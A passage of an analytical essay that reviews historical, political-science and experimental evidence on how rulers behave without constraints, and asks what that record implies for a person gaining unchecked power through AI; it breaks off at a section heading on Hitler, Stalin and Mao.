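# How unconstrained rulers behave, and what their record says about AI-enabled concentration of power

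## What is an unconstrained ruler, and what can past ones tell us?

An unconstrained ruler is one whom no court, party, army, legislature or electorate can reliably overrule or remove. Many emperors, kings and dictators have come close to that position, and historians, political scientists and psychologists have long studied how people behave in it. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask how a person would treat everyone else if AI let them rule without needing anyone's consent. No such ruler has existed, so the nearest evidence comes from people who held great power by older means. It is unclear how well their conduct predicts what an AI-enabled ruler would do.

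The question comes up now because AI might free rulers from depending on other people's labour. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, notes that even dictators need people to use force, carry out policy and produce goods and services. AI systems able to do that work could obey a single person. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its models to hold, says that one reason for them to refuse to help with power grabs is that AI could make the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens unnecessary. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the humans who carry out their orders will tolerate. Two of these three sources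 come from one company. Their arguments concern systems that Forethought placed far beyond the AI of April 2025, and they give a reason to ask how unconstrained rulers behave but do little to answer the question.

People who worry about this outcome mostly expect it to go badly. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says history shows that unchecked power "can lead to tyranny and atrocities". It also lists, among the arguments against working on the problem, that the future might still be all right. Nobody disputes that unchecked power can have these effects, but we would want to know how often it does, under what kind of ruler and above all why, since the reason determines whether the pattern would hold after so large a change in the ruler's position.

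### Constraint is a matter of degree

The *Executive Constraints Concept* in Polity IV, a widely used data set on political institutions, sorts countries into seven categories by how far institutions limit the chief executive's decisions. Any body that can impose such limits counts as an "accountability group". In Western democracies this is usually the legislature. Elsewhere it may be the ruling party, a council of nobles, an independent judiciary, or the army in a country prone to coups. The bottom category, "unlimited authority", covers executives who face no regular limitations. The possibility of being killed by his own officers is not a regular limitation, so a ruler can be in this category and still be preoccupied with that threat.

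A ruler can be free to decide policy and still be unsafe in office. Muammar Qaddafi had wide personal discretion over policy in Libya for about four decades, but rebels killed him in 2011.

### Who can refuse a dictator

Autocracies differ in which insiders, if any, can refuse the ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, classified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. In a personalist dictatorship, such as Qaddafi's Libya, one man, soldier or civilian, controls all three with a narrow group around him. The share of autocracies that were personalist rose steadily over the period, and personalist dictatorship came to rival party rule as the most common form.

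The other main types are institutionalised autocracies, in which a party, a military body, a legislature or a dynasty limits the leader. Turkey after the 1980 coup is a military example. According to *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, the high command planned the coup and the generals voted on it. General Kenan Evren then ruled through a National Security Council made up of the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie. Men who command troops can credibly threaten to depose a ruler who ignores them, which gives him a reason to consult them. The Turkish officers also planned and oversaw the return to civilian rule. Geddes and colleagues class a general as a personalist ruler if his fellow officers no longer constrain him, and one sign they look for is whether he has had other officers killed or jailed.

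In a monarchy, relatives may check the ruler's power. Sultan Said bin Taimur of Oman obstructed investment and development, and in 1970 his son Qabus ousted him at the urging of the rest of the family, with British support. Where brothers and uncles run the main ministries and command the forces, a monarch who ignores them risks being ousted.

Senior party figures can also limit a leader, provided his hold on office depends on them. Having a ruling party does not guarantee that. The United National Independence Party ran Zambia as a dictatorship from the late 1960s until 1991, and its members dominated policy-making, but they had little power over their leader, Kenneth Kaunda. He picked the party's executive committee himself until 1967. After the first internal elections, the committee split along ethnic and regional lines, and he took personal control of it again. Geddes and colleagues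 conclude that members of a leadership group cannot limit a dictator who chooses them.

Data sets define these labels differently. A rival data set by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland counts a dictatorship as military whenever the dictator wears or has ever worn a uniform, which groups Evren with lone strongmen. A finding about "military regimes" in that data set may therefore be partly about regimes that the other classes as personalist. The definition of "personalist" also doesn't imply that these regimes are the most repressive or that their dictators govern worse, which are empirical questions. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist and military dictatorships usually scored somewhat above monarchies and party regimes on Polity's combined scale, where a higher number means more democratic.

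### Counting the people a ruler needs

Another approach is to count the supporters a ruler must keep. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the winning coalition as the minimal set of people whose support the incumbent needs to stay in power. Its members come from the selectorate, the larger group of everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader.

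The size of the coalition affects the cheapest way to buy support. Say a ruler has 100 million dollars to spend. If he needs fifty backers, he can give each of them two million and neglect everyone else. If he needs five million backers, each would get only twenty dollars, and a road or a clinic would probably buy more loyalty. As the coalition grows, the ruler therefore has more reason to shift from private rewards to effective public policy. In the same theory, when the coalition is small relative to the selectorate, the ruler can pay even his insiders less and keep them more loyal.

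Scholars dispute how well this works for dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, questions whether either concept is of much use where formal institutions for changing leaders are absent or have no effect. Geddes and colleagues agree that the people whose support a dictator needs are central, but they put more weight on what interests those people represent and whether they can restrain him. A military junta and a personalist dictatorship might have coalitions of equal size and act quite differently. That seems a fair criticism of looking only at coalition size, but the concept of a winning coalition is still useful for describing the extreme case, a ruler whose coalition contains only himself.

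Mass killing, the worst of what rulers do, is the intentional killing of large numbers of noncombatants. Many data sets count an episode once it passes 1,000 deaths and some use a far higher threshold, so two studies can report very different frequencies without disagreeing about any event. Geddes and colleagues calculate that dictatorships committed nearly 85% of mass killings by governments from 1989 to 2010, leaving out Rwanda in 1994 as hard to classify. This figure does not measure the share of dictators who commit mass killings, and they also note that many dictatorships refrain from oppressing their citizens.

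### Selection, change and incentives

If unconstrained rulers are cruel more often than others, the cause could be selection, change or incentives. Selection means that contests for power favour ruthless people, so rulers differ from everyone else before they take power. Change means that holding power alters people who started out ordinary. The incentives explanation is that the ruler's situation rewards cruelty, so most people in his place would act much as he does.

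A hypothetical case shows how hard these are to tell apart. A president has been in office for ten years when a miners' strike in a northern town turns into a revolt against him. He sends troops with orders to shoot, and four hundred people die.

We can't tell from the four hundred deaths alone which of three explanations is true. He may always have been brutal. He had two rivals murdered on his way up, while people with more scruples dropped out of the contest, and he would have been just as brutal if he had only become a provincial police chief. Or he may have taken office as a mild and fairly conscientious man, and ten years of flattery and instant obedience changed him until the miners hardly seemed real to him. Or he may be no crueller than his neighbours but was frightened, because if he had left the town alone, other towns might have followed its example and his generals might have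 decided that he was finished.

A personalist dictator who looks at what happened to his peers would have good reason to fear losing office and to hold on to it. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, against 37% of leaders in party regimes. Only 16% of personalist leaders escaped all three fates when a new dictatorship replaced theirs, compared with 36% when a democracy did. These are raw proportions, and the leaders who fared worst may have done so because they ruled worst.

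Now make the same president perfectly safe. Nobody can depose him, machines work the mines, and a strike threatens nothing.

If selection explains the massacre, power removed obstacles for the ruler without changing him. A different person in his place would behave differently, so the average past dictator is a poor guide to a ruler who came to power another way, such as by inheriting a throne or running a company. If holding power changed him, keeping him safe would not solve the problem, because he would get worse with every year in which nobody contradicted him. A decent successor would eventually get worse too.

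If incentives explain the ruler's behavior, then without them he would have no reason to order the shooting. He would also have no reason to build a clinic to keep the capital's residents quiet, or to make sure miners were healthy enough to dig. With the pressures behind both his cruelty and his generosity gone, his behavior would depend on whatever he happened to want. So even someone who thinks that incentives account for nearly everything in the historical record needs a view about selection and change before predicting how a fully secure ruler would behave. People who argue that dictators kill mainly out of fear can easily miss this.

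In practice the causes mix. Where losing power means death, humane and cautious people have good reason not to compete for it, so a dangerous system also affects who becomes ruler. Years of living under threat can change a person as much as years of comfort. Evidence is most useful when one of these factors varies while the others stay roughly fixed. Experimenters can assign power at random, which removes selection, though the amounts of power are tiny. Heirs gain thrones without having to fight for them. Rulers also differ in how secure they are, from those who expect to govern for life to those who could lose power within a month.

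### No ruler has yet been free of other people

All of this evidence shares one limit. Every ruler on record has depended on helpers, faced possible rivals and expected to die.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs the help of a secret police and its informers. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reprints the passage with a commentary by Roger Berkowitz. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change a ruler's need for helpers, and in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) she noted that others expected them "within a very few years". Berkowitz adds that someone must still build, program and maintain the machines, so no tyrant is wholly self-sufficient, though he thinks an electrician can justify his job more easily than a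 secret policeman can.

The rates at which autocrats lose office show how much rivals threaten them. Monarchs are the safest. Geddes and colleagues put their risk of ouster at about 5% a year, excluding natural death and foreign invasion. At a constant 5%, only about 36% would go twenty years without being ousted. Military dictators faced a risk of 16% to 20% a year, which would remove half of them within three to four years. Even personalist dictators, who come closest to having no constraints, often keep their discretion by balancing competing groups of supporters, including the army, against one another.

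The gap between these rulers and a fully secure one could mislead us in either direction. If past rulers killed mainly out of fear, their record makes a secure ruler look worse than he would be. It makes him look better than he would be if they were held back by officers who balked, by their need for their subjects' labour, and by the risk that a successor would undo everything. More cases of the same kind would not settle the question, because those dictators also had to pay bodyguards and needed an heir. We can learn more by comparing past rulers who were somewhat safer than others, or who needed their subjects somewhat less.

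## Does holding power change how people behave?

In April 1887 the English historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He was writing to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman who was publishing a history of the papacy. Acton, himself a Catholic, thought Creighton was too lenient towards popes who had persecuted heretics. He believed Creighton wanted historians to give popes and kings the benefit of the doubt, and he argued that their great power was a reason to judge them more severely.

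Acton was generalising from history, where it is hard to separate how power changes people from what kind of people gain it. He seems to have believed that both matter, since he added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by assigning power at random, as psychologists usually do.

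Incentives could still explain the behavior. Someone who takes more money after gaining control of a larger pot may have been changed by power, or may take more only because more is available.

### Imagined and simulated power

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes an early experiment on whether power changes behavior, which the psychologist David Kipnis published in 1972. Twenty-eight business students supervised workers in a simulated job. Half of them could raise or cut workers' pay or transfer them, while the other half could only use persuasion. The supervisors with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in just 16% of them.

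The supervisors with formal powers used them, which isn't very surprising, but they also rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did and were less likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Only 35% of them (about five of fourteen) wanted to meet a worker for coffee or a coke afterwards, compared with 79% (about eleven of fourteen) of the supervisors without formal powers. Some of this may have an innocent explanation, because a supervisor who has just offered a raise has reason to think the worker is working for the raise.

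MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's study, so he ran a pilot with seven participants for his undergraduate thesis. In 28 attempts to motivate fictitious workers, the participants threatened punishment only twice. He suggested that blatant use of power had become less acceptable since 1972. But every participant with formal powers also offered a raise. MacLellan did not count this as using power, although raises were among the powers Kipnis had given his participants. The pilot is almost no evidence for or against Kipnis's findings, because it had so few participants and counted uses of power differently.

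In a more famous simulation, at Stanford in 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners. He ended it after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. Thibault Le Texier, who studied the experiment's archives, reported in 2019 that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to treat prisoners. The guards' cruelty is therefore at least partly evidence of how people behave when following instructions.

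In many later experiments, participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or played a manager for an hour, and then answered questions or made small decisions. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, warns that these experiments are open to what psychologists call a demand effect. A person who has just written an essay about being powerful can guess what the study is about and may act as powerful people are supposed to act. The criticism comes from *Interpersonal Power*, a review of research on power in organisations by Sturm and Antonakis (2014). If the criticism is right, some of these experiments measured what participants believe about powerful people.

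### Findings that failed or are in doubt

A well-known claim is that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view. Adam Galinsky and colleagues primed some people to feel powerful and others to feel powerless, then asked them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who felt powerful were more likely to draw it as if they were reading it themselves, which makes it backwards for anyone looking at them. Like other priming results, this one may reflect demand effects, in which participants do what they think the experimenters expect. The way someone draws a letter is also weak evidence of indifference to other people's suffering.

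An experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park points the other way. MacLellan recounts that participants played either a professor or a student and exchanged emails about a meeting, and those playing professors remembered more details of the exchange. One reading is that people pay more attention to an interaction when they feel responsible for it. If so, how much attention powerful people pay depends on how they understand their job.

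The evidence for power posing is weaker. Its proponents claimed that standing or sitting in an expansive posture makes people feel powerful, changes their hormone levels and makes them more willing to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this in 2015 on a large sample of men and women and found no effect on hormones or risk tolerance.

Another group of papers is suspect because they share an author. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, admitted in 2011 that he had fabricated data in many publications. He had co-written several papers on power, including one with Joris Lammers and Janka Stoker in 2009 that distinguished power over others from freedom from others' influence. They reported that the two kinds of power had opposite effects on stereotyping, but that both made people bolder. Stapel's name on a paper doesn't prove that its data were false. *Replication of Study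 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated one of the 2009 experiments with 295 people, compared with 113 in the original. It found no effect on boldness. People with power over others did stereotype less than people with personal freedom, but the difference was considerably smaller than in the original, and neither group differed significantly from people given no power.

The distinction is relevant to rulers, though this evidence for it is thin. An unconstrained ruler has both kinds of power, and we don't know which, if either, would cause the harm.

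### Control over other people's money

Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems. Bendahan and colleagues used a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others have to accept the result. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and three or four ways to divide the money. No leader knew that other leaders had more or less power, so participants were less able to guess what the study was testing.

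The default division gave the leader 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the followers lost 60 between them. Half of the leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 while the followers lost 180 between them. So for every five points a leader took, the followers lost six, however much power the leader had. Leaders and followers sat in the same room, but the leaders did not know which followers were theirs. The leaders went home with between 12 and 21 dollars.

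In 2019 Giurge and colleagues published results from the same game, played for euros by business undergraduates at another European university. They analysed 149 leaders. The table shows the share who chose to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. The first column of results comes from a statistical model and the second from a simple count.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
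|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The later experiment replicated only half of the original result. In both experiments, a fourth option made selfish choices much more common. Having more followers had a large effect in the Swiss experiment but showed no effect in the later one. The later sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, but a jump of 20 percentage points should have shown up at least faintly.

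The effect of having more followers can also be explained without any change in the leader. Three followers shared the loss of 60 points, so each lost only 20, and taking a little from three people may seem less bad than taking a lot from one.

The fourth option raises a similar problem, since it tripled the largest amount that a leader could take. In the study by Giurge and colleagues, 25% of leaders with three options and 29% of those with four chose the milder selfish option. Another 22% of those with four options took the most lucrative one, which accounts for nearly all of the extra selfishness. Having more to decide may have weakened leaders' consciences, or some people may be unwilling to cheat others for 2.50 euros but willing to do it for 7.50.

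Bendahan and colleagues have a model that bears on this. A leader who takes an amount x gets

U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

In the model by Bendahan and colleagues, a leader gains a fixed amount from each unit taken. Taking more than others would accept as fair also causes the leader some discomfort for each extra unit, and they suppose that this discomfort falls as power rises. A leader will break the norm when the gain per unit is larger than the discomfort per unit. On these assumptions, a bigger prize alone would not tempt anyone new, because the gain and the discomfort both grow in proportion to the amount taken above the norm. Any new norm-breakers would therefore show that power had changed the person by lowering their discomfort.

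But people may be deterred from breaking the norm at all by something that stays the same whatever the gain, such as having to think of themselves as cheats. A large gain might outweigh that deterrent when a small one doesn't. A bigger prize could then lead more people to break the norm without changing anyone's conscience. I know of people who would return a wallet with twenty dollars in it but hesitate over one with ten thousand, and the experiment cannot rule out that people like them explain its result.

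The second Swiss experiment, which had 240 students, tracked its 168 leaders over time. Before learning who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed taking money at the followers' expense, and everyone heard the result. Each leader then made fifteen decisions in three stages. In the first stage, all the leaders had one follower and three options. Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers in the second stage and the lucrative fourth option in the third.

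Among leaders who had not endorsed selfish choices in the vote, 47% of the low-power group and 19% of the high-power group never made one in the last two stages. So most of these leaders in both groups broke a rule they had just subscribed to, and those with more power were more likely to break it.

The modelled probability that a high-power leader would choose selfishly all five times in a stage was 20% in the first stage, 25% in the second and 39% in the third. The first rise came with the extra followers and was of borderline significance, and the larger second rise came with the larger prize. Leaders who kept one follower and three options throughout stayed at 13% to 15%, so fifteen rounds of deciding someone else's pay did not by themselves make people greedier. This is weak evidence against the idea that holding power gradually corrupts people, but the experiment was far too short to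 rule it out.

### Does power amplify what is already there?

A rival to Acton's view is that power frees people to act on the dispositions they already have, making selfish people more selfish and kind people kinder. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012), which combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. The paper measured people's moral identity, meaning how central being moral was to their sense of self. Those who felt powerful acted more in their own interest if their moral identity was weak, and less if it was strong. The paper attributes this difference to moral awareness, which power raised in people with a strong moral identity and lowered in those with a weak one. On this account, power may improve some people's behavior by making them quicker to notice that a decision has a moral side.

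A 2001 experiment by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh fits the same pattern. They selected students who tended to think about others' needs and students who tended to think in terms of exchange, then had them divide work between themselves and absent participants. According to MacLellan, the exchange-minded students left more of the work to the absent participants, while those who thought about others' needs took on more themselves. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a narrative review that mostly supports Acton's view, describes brain-imaging work in which power weakened activity linked to self-restraint, particularly in people who already favoured themselves.

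The Swiss results fit poorly with this view. Bendahan and colleagues expected honest people to resist the effect of power, and measured honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks before the game. Honest leaders started out less selfish, but their behaviour worsened about as much as everyone else's as their power grew. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because honesty and moral identity are different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders control over cash. Still, if real temptation is the better test, choosing an honest person gives some protection at the start but doesn't stop their behaviour from getting worse as they gain power.

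Testosterone seemed to make a difference. Bendahan and colleagues measured it in saliva and found that power raised selfish behaviour more than twice as steeply in leaders with high levels as in those with low levels. They could not assign hormone levels at random, and men in the sample had over five times as much testosterone as women, so the result depends heavily on how well the analysis separated testosterone from sex. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism, in particular the sense of being entitled to exploit others, explains the link. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that they found higher testosterone associated with entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Both experiments suggest that power affects some people much more than others, which is part of what the amplification view claims, but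 neither shows that power makes anyone behave better.

Giurge and colleagues tested leaders' moral reasoning after the leaders learned how much power they had and before they divided the money. The leaders worked through three dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose to a patient in pain. They were scored on how much weight they put on principles of justice and the common good. The average score was 39 out of 100, and leaders with three followers scored about 7 points lower than leaders with one, a moderate effect of roughly half a standard deviation.

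Yet these leaders did not take more money. Giurge and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that weaker moral reasoning led indirectly to more selfish choices, but the result disappeared when they controlled for age, gender and a few other variables. Leaders with three followers also tended to be in larger groups, which might account for some of the difference in scores. If the effect is real, it is one of the few in these experiments that a bigger prize cannot explain.

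### What the pooled evidence shows

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give mixed answers depending on what they count. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. The studies all gave people a temporary sense of power and then measured whether they helped or shared. The meta-analysis found no significant effect overall. One of its models, which adjusted for the share of women in each sample, put the average effect at −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.10. That interval is consistent with a modest reduction in helping or sharing but practically excludes a large one. How experimenters induced the feeling of power made no detectable difference.

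*Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior (2023)* combined 132 samples and reached a result closer to Acton's view. Power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person gets from others, was associated with less. This is compatible with a null result for generosity, because cheating is different from failing to help. Power and status usually come together in ordinary life, which may also matter for rulers. A respected manager has something to lose by behaving badly, whereas a dictator can keep his power after losing everyone's respect.

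*Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes the largest synthesis of this research, a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies led by Tyler Sabey, a management researcher at the school. His team found good support for the theory that power makes people pursue rewards and act with less inhibition. Emotion explained more of the effect than changes in thinking did. The school's account concludes that power amplifies the traits leaders already have. The team's finding is compatible with that conclusion, because boldness can serve generous or selfish aims, but it doesn't show which aims most people would pursue.

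*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) used 154 papers to separate the effects of holding power from those of feeling powerful. Holding power made people feel powerful, which made them less inhibited, but it also had a direct effect that made them more inhibited. One possible reason for the direct effect is that a real position brings duties and something to lose. If that is right, experiments that induce only the feeling, such as by having people recall a time they had power, would overstate how reckless office makes people. A ruler with nothing to lose might behave more like the participants in those experiments than like an ordinary official.

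Some recent studies link power to better behaviour. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status (2025)* reports that people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help even if it hurt their reputation. In a further study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game. This last result is a correlation, and it may be that generous people feel more powerful. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that power makes people selfish. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* finds that people with less power lie more to promote themselves.

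Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Acton's. Power reliably makes people less inhibited, and they take more when there is more to take. It is uncertain whether power makes the average person worse in other respects, and if it does, the effect is probably modest.

### Politicians in office

Close elections come nearest to assigning real office at random, because candidates who barely win should resemble candidates who barely lose. In a 2009 study of postwar British politics, Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller used close elections to compare the wealth that parliamentary candidates left when they died. Serving in the House of Commons almost doubled the wealth of Conservative members but made no discernible difference to Labour members. The Conservatives gained mostly from outside jobs that their position helped them get.

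This evidence that office brings private gain is much stronger than a laboratory could provide, and it covers whole careers. It is weaker evidence that office changes character, because most of the gain was legal and the contrast between the parties suggests that opportunities and party norms mattered at least as much as any effect of office on the individual. Backbench members of parliament are also among the politicians least like an unconstrained ruler.

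In the same year, David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson went further and proposed that long or successful tenure can produce an acquired personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. Its signs include contempt for advice, excessive confidence, loss of contact with reality and a tendency to identify oneself with the nation. They reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that several had developed it, including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

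The evidence for hubris syndrome is weak, though the idea matches many accounts of ageing dictators. Owen and Davidson worked from the public record and did not examine the leaders. They also knew how the leaders' decisions had turned out, and a leader whose gamble fails looks more hubristic than one whose gamble succeeds. Several of the signs overlap with narcissism, which a leader may have had before taking office. To show that office caused the change, a study would need ratings of the same people before and after they took power, made by judges who did not know which period they were rating, and a comparison with similar people who never reached the top. Without such a study, the syndrome is a hypothesis about what long tenure does to leaders and cannot count as separate evidence of that effect.

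### From a laboratory to a palace

The longest Swiss game lasted fifteen decisions, while a dictator may rule for thirty years. If flattery and obedience change people slowly, laboratory results understate the effect of power. If people get used to power, the results overstate it. The low-power leaders behaved steadily, which gives no sign of either. Long rule also changes the people being ruled. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse (2025)* describes an experiment in which one member of each group could punish the others. Participants broadly agreed that it was wrong for that person to contribute too little while forcing the others to contribute more. But those randomly exposed to such treatment judged it less harshly afterwards than those who were not. Over decades, a ruler might therefore face less and less disapproval for the same conduct, and a short experiment would miss most of that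 change.

The stakes are also small. A few dollars tempt people less than a national treasury would, and participants in both money experiments became more selfish when the prize grew, so the results probably understate how much rulers will take. They could well overstate how cruel rulers will be. Losing three euros does a student no serious harm, and someone who would take that money from a stranger might never order an arrest. Researchers cannot ethically test how many people would order one.

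Participants also know that researchers will see what they do, which probably restrains them and again makes power look less harmful than it is. Zhu and colleagues found that the effect of power on helping depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022), 140 people watched either a film about power or a nature documentary and then divided money with a stranger in need. Whether the film about power made them more generous depended on the experimenter being in the room. If powerful people are kind partly for an audience, a ruler who no longer cares what anyone thinks could behave much worse than these participants.

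Business students aren't representative of people in general, and using them as subjects probably makes power look worse than it is. MacLellan cites experiments by Charles Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes in which business and economics students contributed much less to a common pot than nurses did. But experimenters choose their leaders at random. If the people who win real struggles for power are more ruthless than average, the experiments would understate how badly rulers behave, even if the subjects were nurses.

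The followers in the money games could not refuse, retaliate or depose anyone, and the leaders did not need them for anything. In that respect, the games are closer to the case of a fully secure ruler than any dictatorship in history has been. Fear cannot explain why some leaders took the money. When given the most power on offer, about a fifth of the Swiss leaders and about half of the leaders in Giurge and colleagues' study declined to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. But the leaders were all students again an hour later, and none of them had to decide what to do with people who would be in their power for life.

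## Are the people who reach absolute power worse than average?

Most dictators had to beat rivals to gain power. According to the selection explanation, such contests favour ruthless people. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that the instability and weak rule of law that make a dictatorship possible also put anyone reluctant to murder or betray at a considerable disadvantage. People who crave power are also more likely to compete for it. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) extends the argument to someone who takes over the world with AI. Davidson expects such a person to be self-obsessed and possibly vengeful or sadistic, though a contest fought with AI might reward different qualities.

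### How a rare trait becomes common

The size of this effect depends on how much ruthlessness helps and how many times a person has to win. Suppose that 100,000 people want to rule a country and that 1,000 of them are ruthless. They have to get through four rounds of competition, such as joining the party's inner circle or surviving a purge. In each round, an ordinary competitor has a 10% chance of getting through and a ruthless one a 30% chance.

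| Rounds completed | Ruthless | Others | Share who are ruthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 9,900 | 3% |
| 2 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 45% |

One competitor in a hundred was ruthless at the start, and nearly half of the last eighteen are. In general, if a share p of the competitors have a trait that multiplies their overall chance of winning by m, their share among the winners is

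pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Here p is 0.01 and m is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If ruthlessness multiplied the odds by only 1.5 in each round, m would be about 5, and only 5% of the winners would be ruthless. If ruthless people alarmed their colleagues, who then got rid of them, m could fall below one and the contest would favour decent people. Nobody has measured m for dictators.

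### Dark traits in the general population

Psychologists usually study ruthlessness through three overlapping traits called the dark triad. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with little concern for morality. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Althaus and Baumann add sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain.

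Everyone has these traits to some degree, so the number of people who count as psychopaths depends on where the cutoff is set. In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of the general adult population and put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%. In studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard clinical test, it was 1.2%. Starting with 4.5% instead of 1% in the example above would raise the final share from 45% to 79%. Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder, the clinical form of narcissism, run from about zero to 6%. Machiavellianism and everyday sadism are not diagnoses, and researchers have no agreed cutoff for either.

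These figures may also miss the people who matter most here. The checklist covers two groups of characteristics. One includes cruelty, grandiosity and manipulativeness, and the other includes impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone with only the first group is probably more dangerous than someone with both. Such a person has no reason to see a therapist and may never go to prison, so clinicians rarely get to study one. A long struggle for power would presumably favor people with more self-control.

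Dark traits may help candidates win elections. Alessandro Nai, of the University of Amsterdam, used expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections and found that those rated higher in psychopathy did better, as did those rated higher in conscientiousness and openness to experience. The psychologist Craig Neumann says in PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* that people with malevolent traits "do not get ahead" despite their tendency to cheat and manipulate, but he was describing ordinary citizens. Both findings could be right if ruthlessness hurts most careers and helps in a few. We can't infer much from either about contests in which the losers die, where ruthlessness probably helps more.

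### Expert ratings of strongmen

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared leaders with autocratic tendencies with other politicians. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates from 81 elections held between 2016 and 2019, with about six scholars rating each candidate. Nai and Toros classed 14 candidates as autocrats, among them Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Rodrigo Duterte. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

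| Trait | The 14 "autocrats" | Other right-wing candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The 14 also scored lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. All of them were on the right, so the fairest comparison is with other right-wing candidates. In that comparison, the gap in psychopathy shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.5, and the gap in Machiavellianism narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger psychopathy gap could come from the experts, who leaned somewhat left on average.

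A more serious problem is that the experts knew what these leaders had done. They were asked, for example, whether a candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive". Duterte had openly defended extrajudicial killings in his war on drugs, so an expert would naturally call him callous, but that rating can't help explain the killings. Nai and Toros did not tell the experts who counted as an autocrat, which removes one source of bias. But they picked the 14 partly because observers already described them as autocrats, and they describe all 14 as combative politicians who regularly threaten their opponents. It isn't surprising that people with that reputation score low on agreeableness.

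The scores of Putin, Erdoğan and Orbán might also reflect how power changed them, because each had governed for years before the experts rated him. The 14 leaders are poor stand-ins for absolute rulers. They all came to power through elections, and one of them, Serzh Sargsyan of Armenia, resigned in 2018 because of street protests, six days into a new term.

The democratic politicians in the comparison group are not very humble either. Narcissism was the trait on which the 157 candidates scored highest on average, and Emmanuel Macron was among those who scored above 3.5. However, Nai and Toros cite a survey in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility, though these were self-reports and politicians have some reason to make themselves look good. The candidate ratings are weak evidence that strongmen differ from other politicians, and they don't measure how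 either group differs from the public.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

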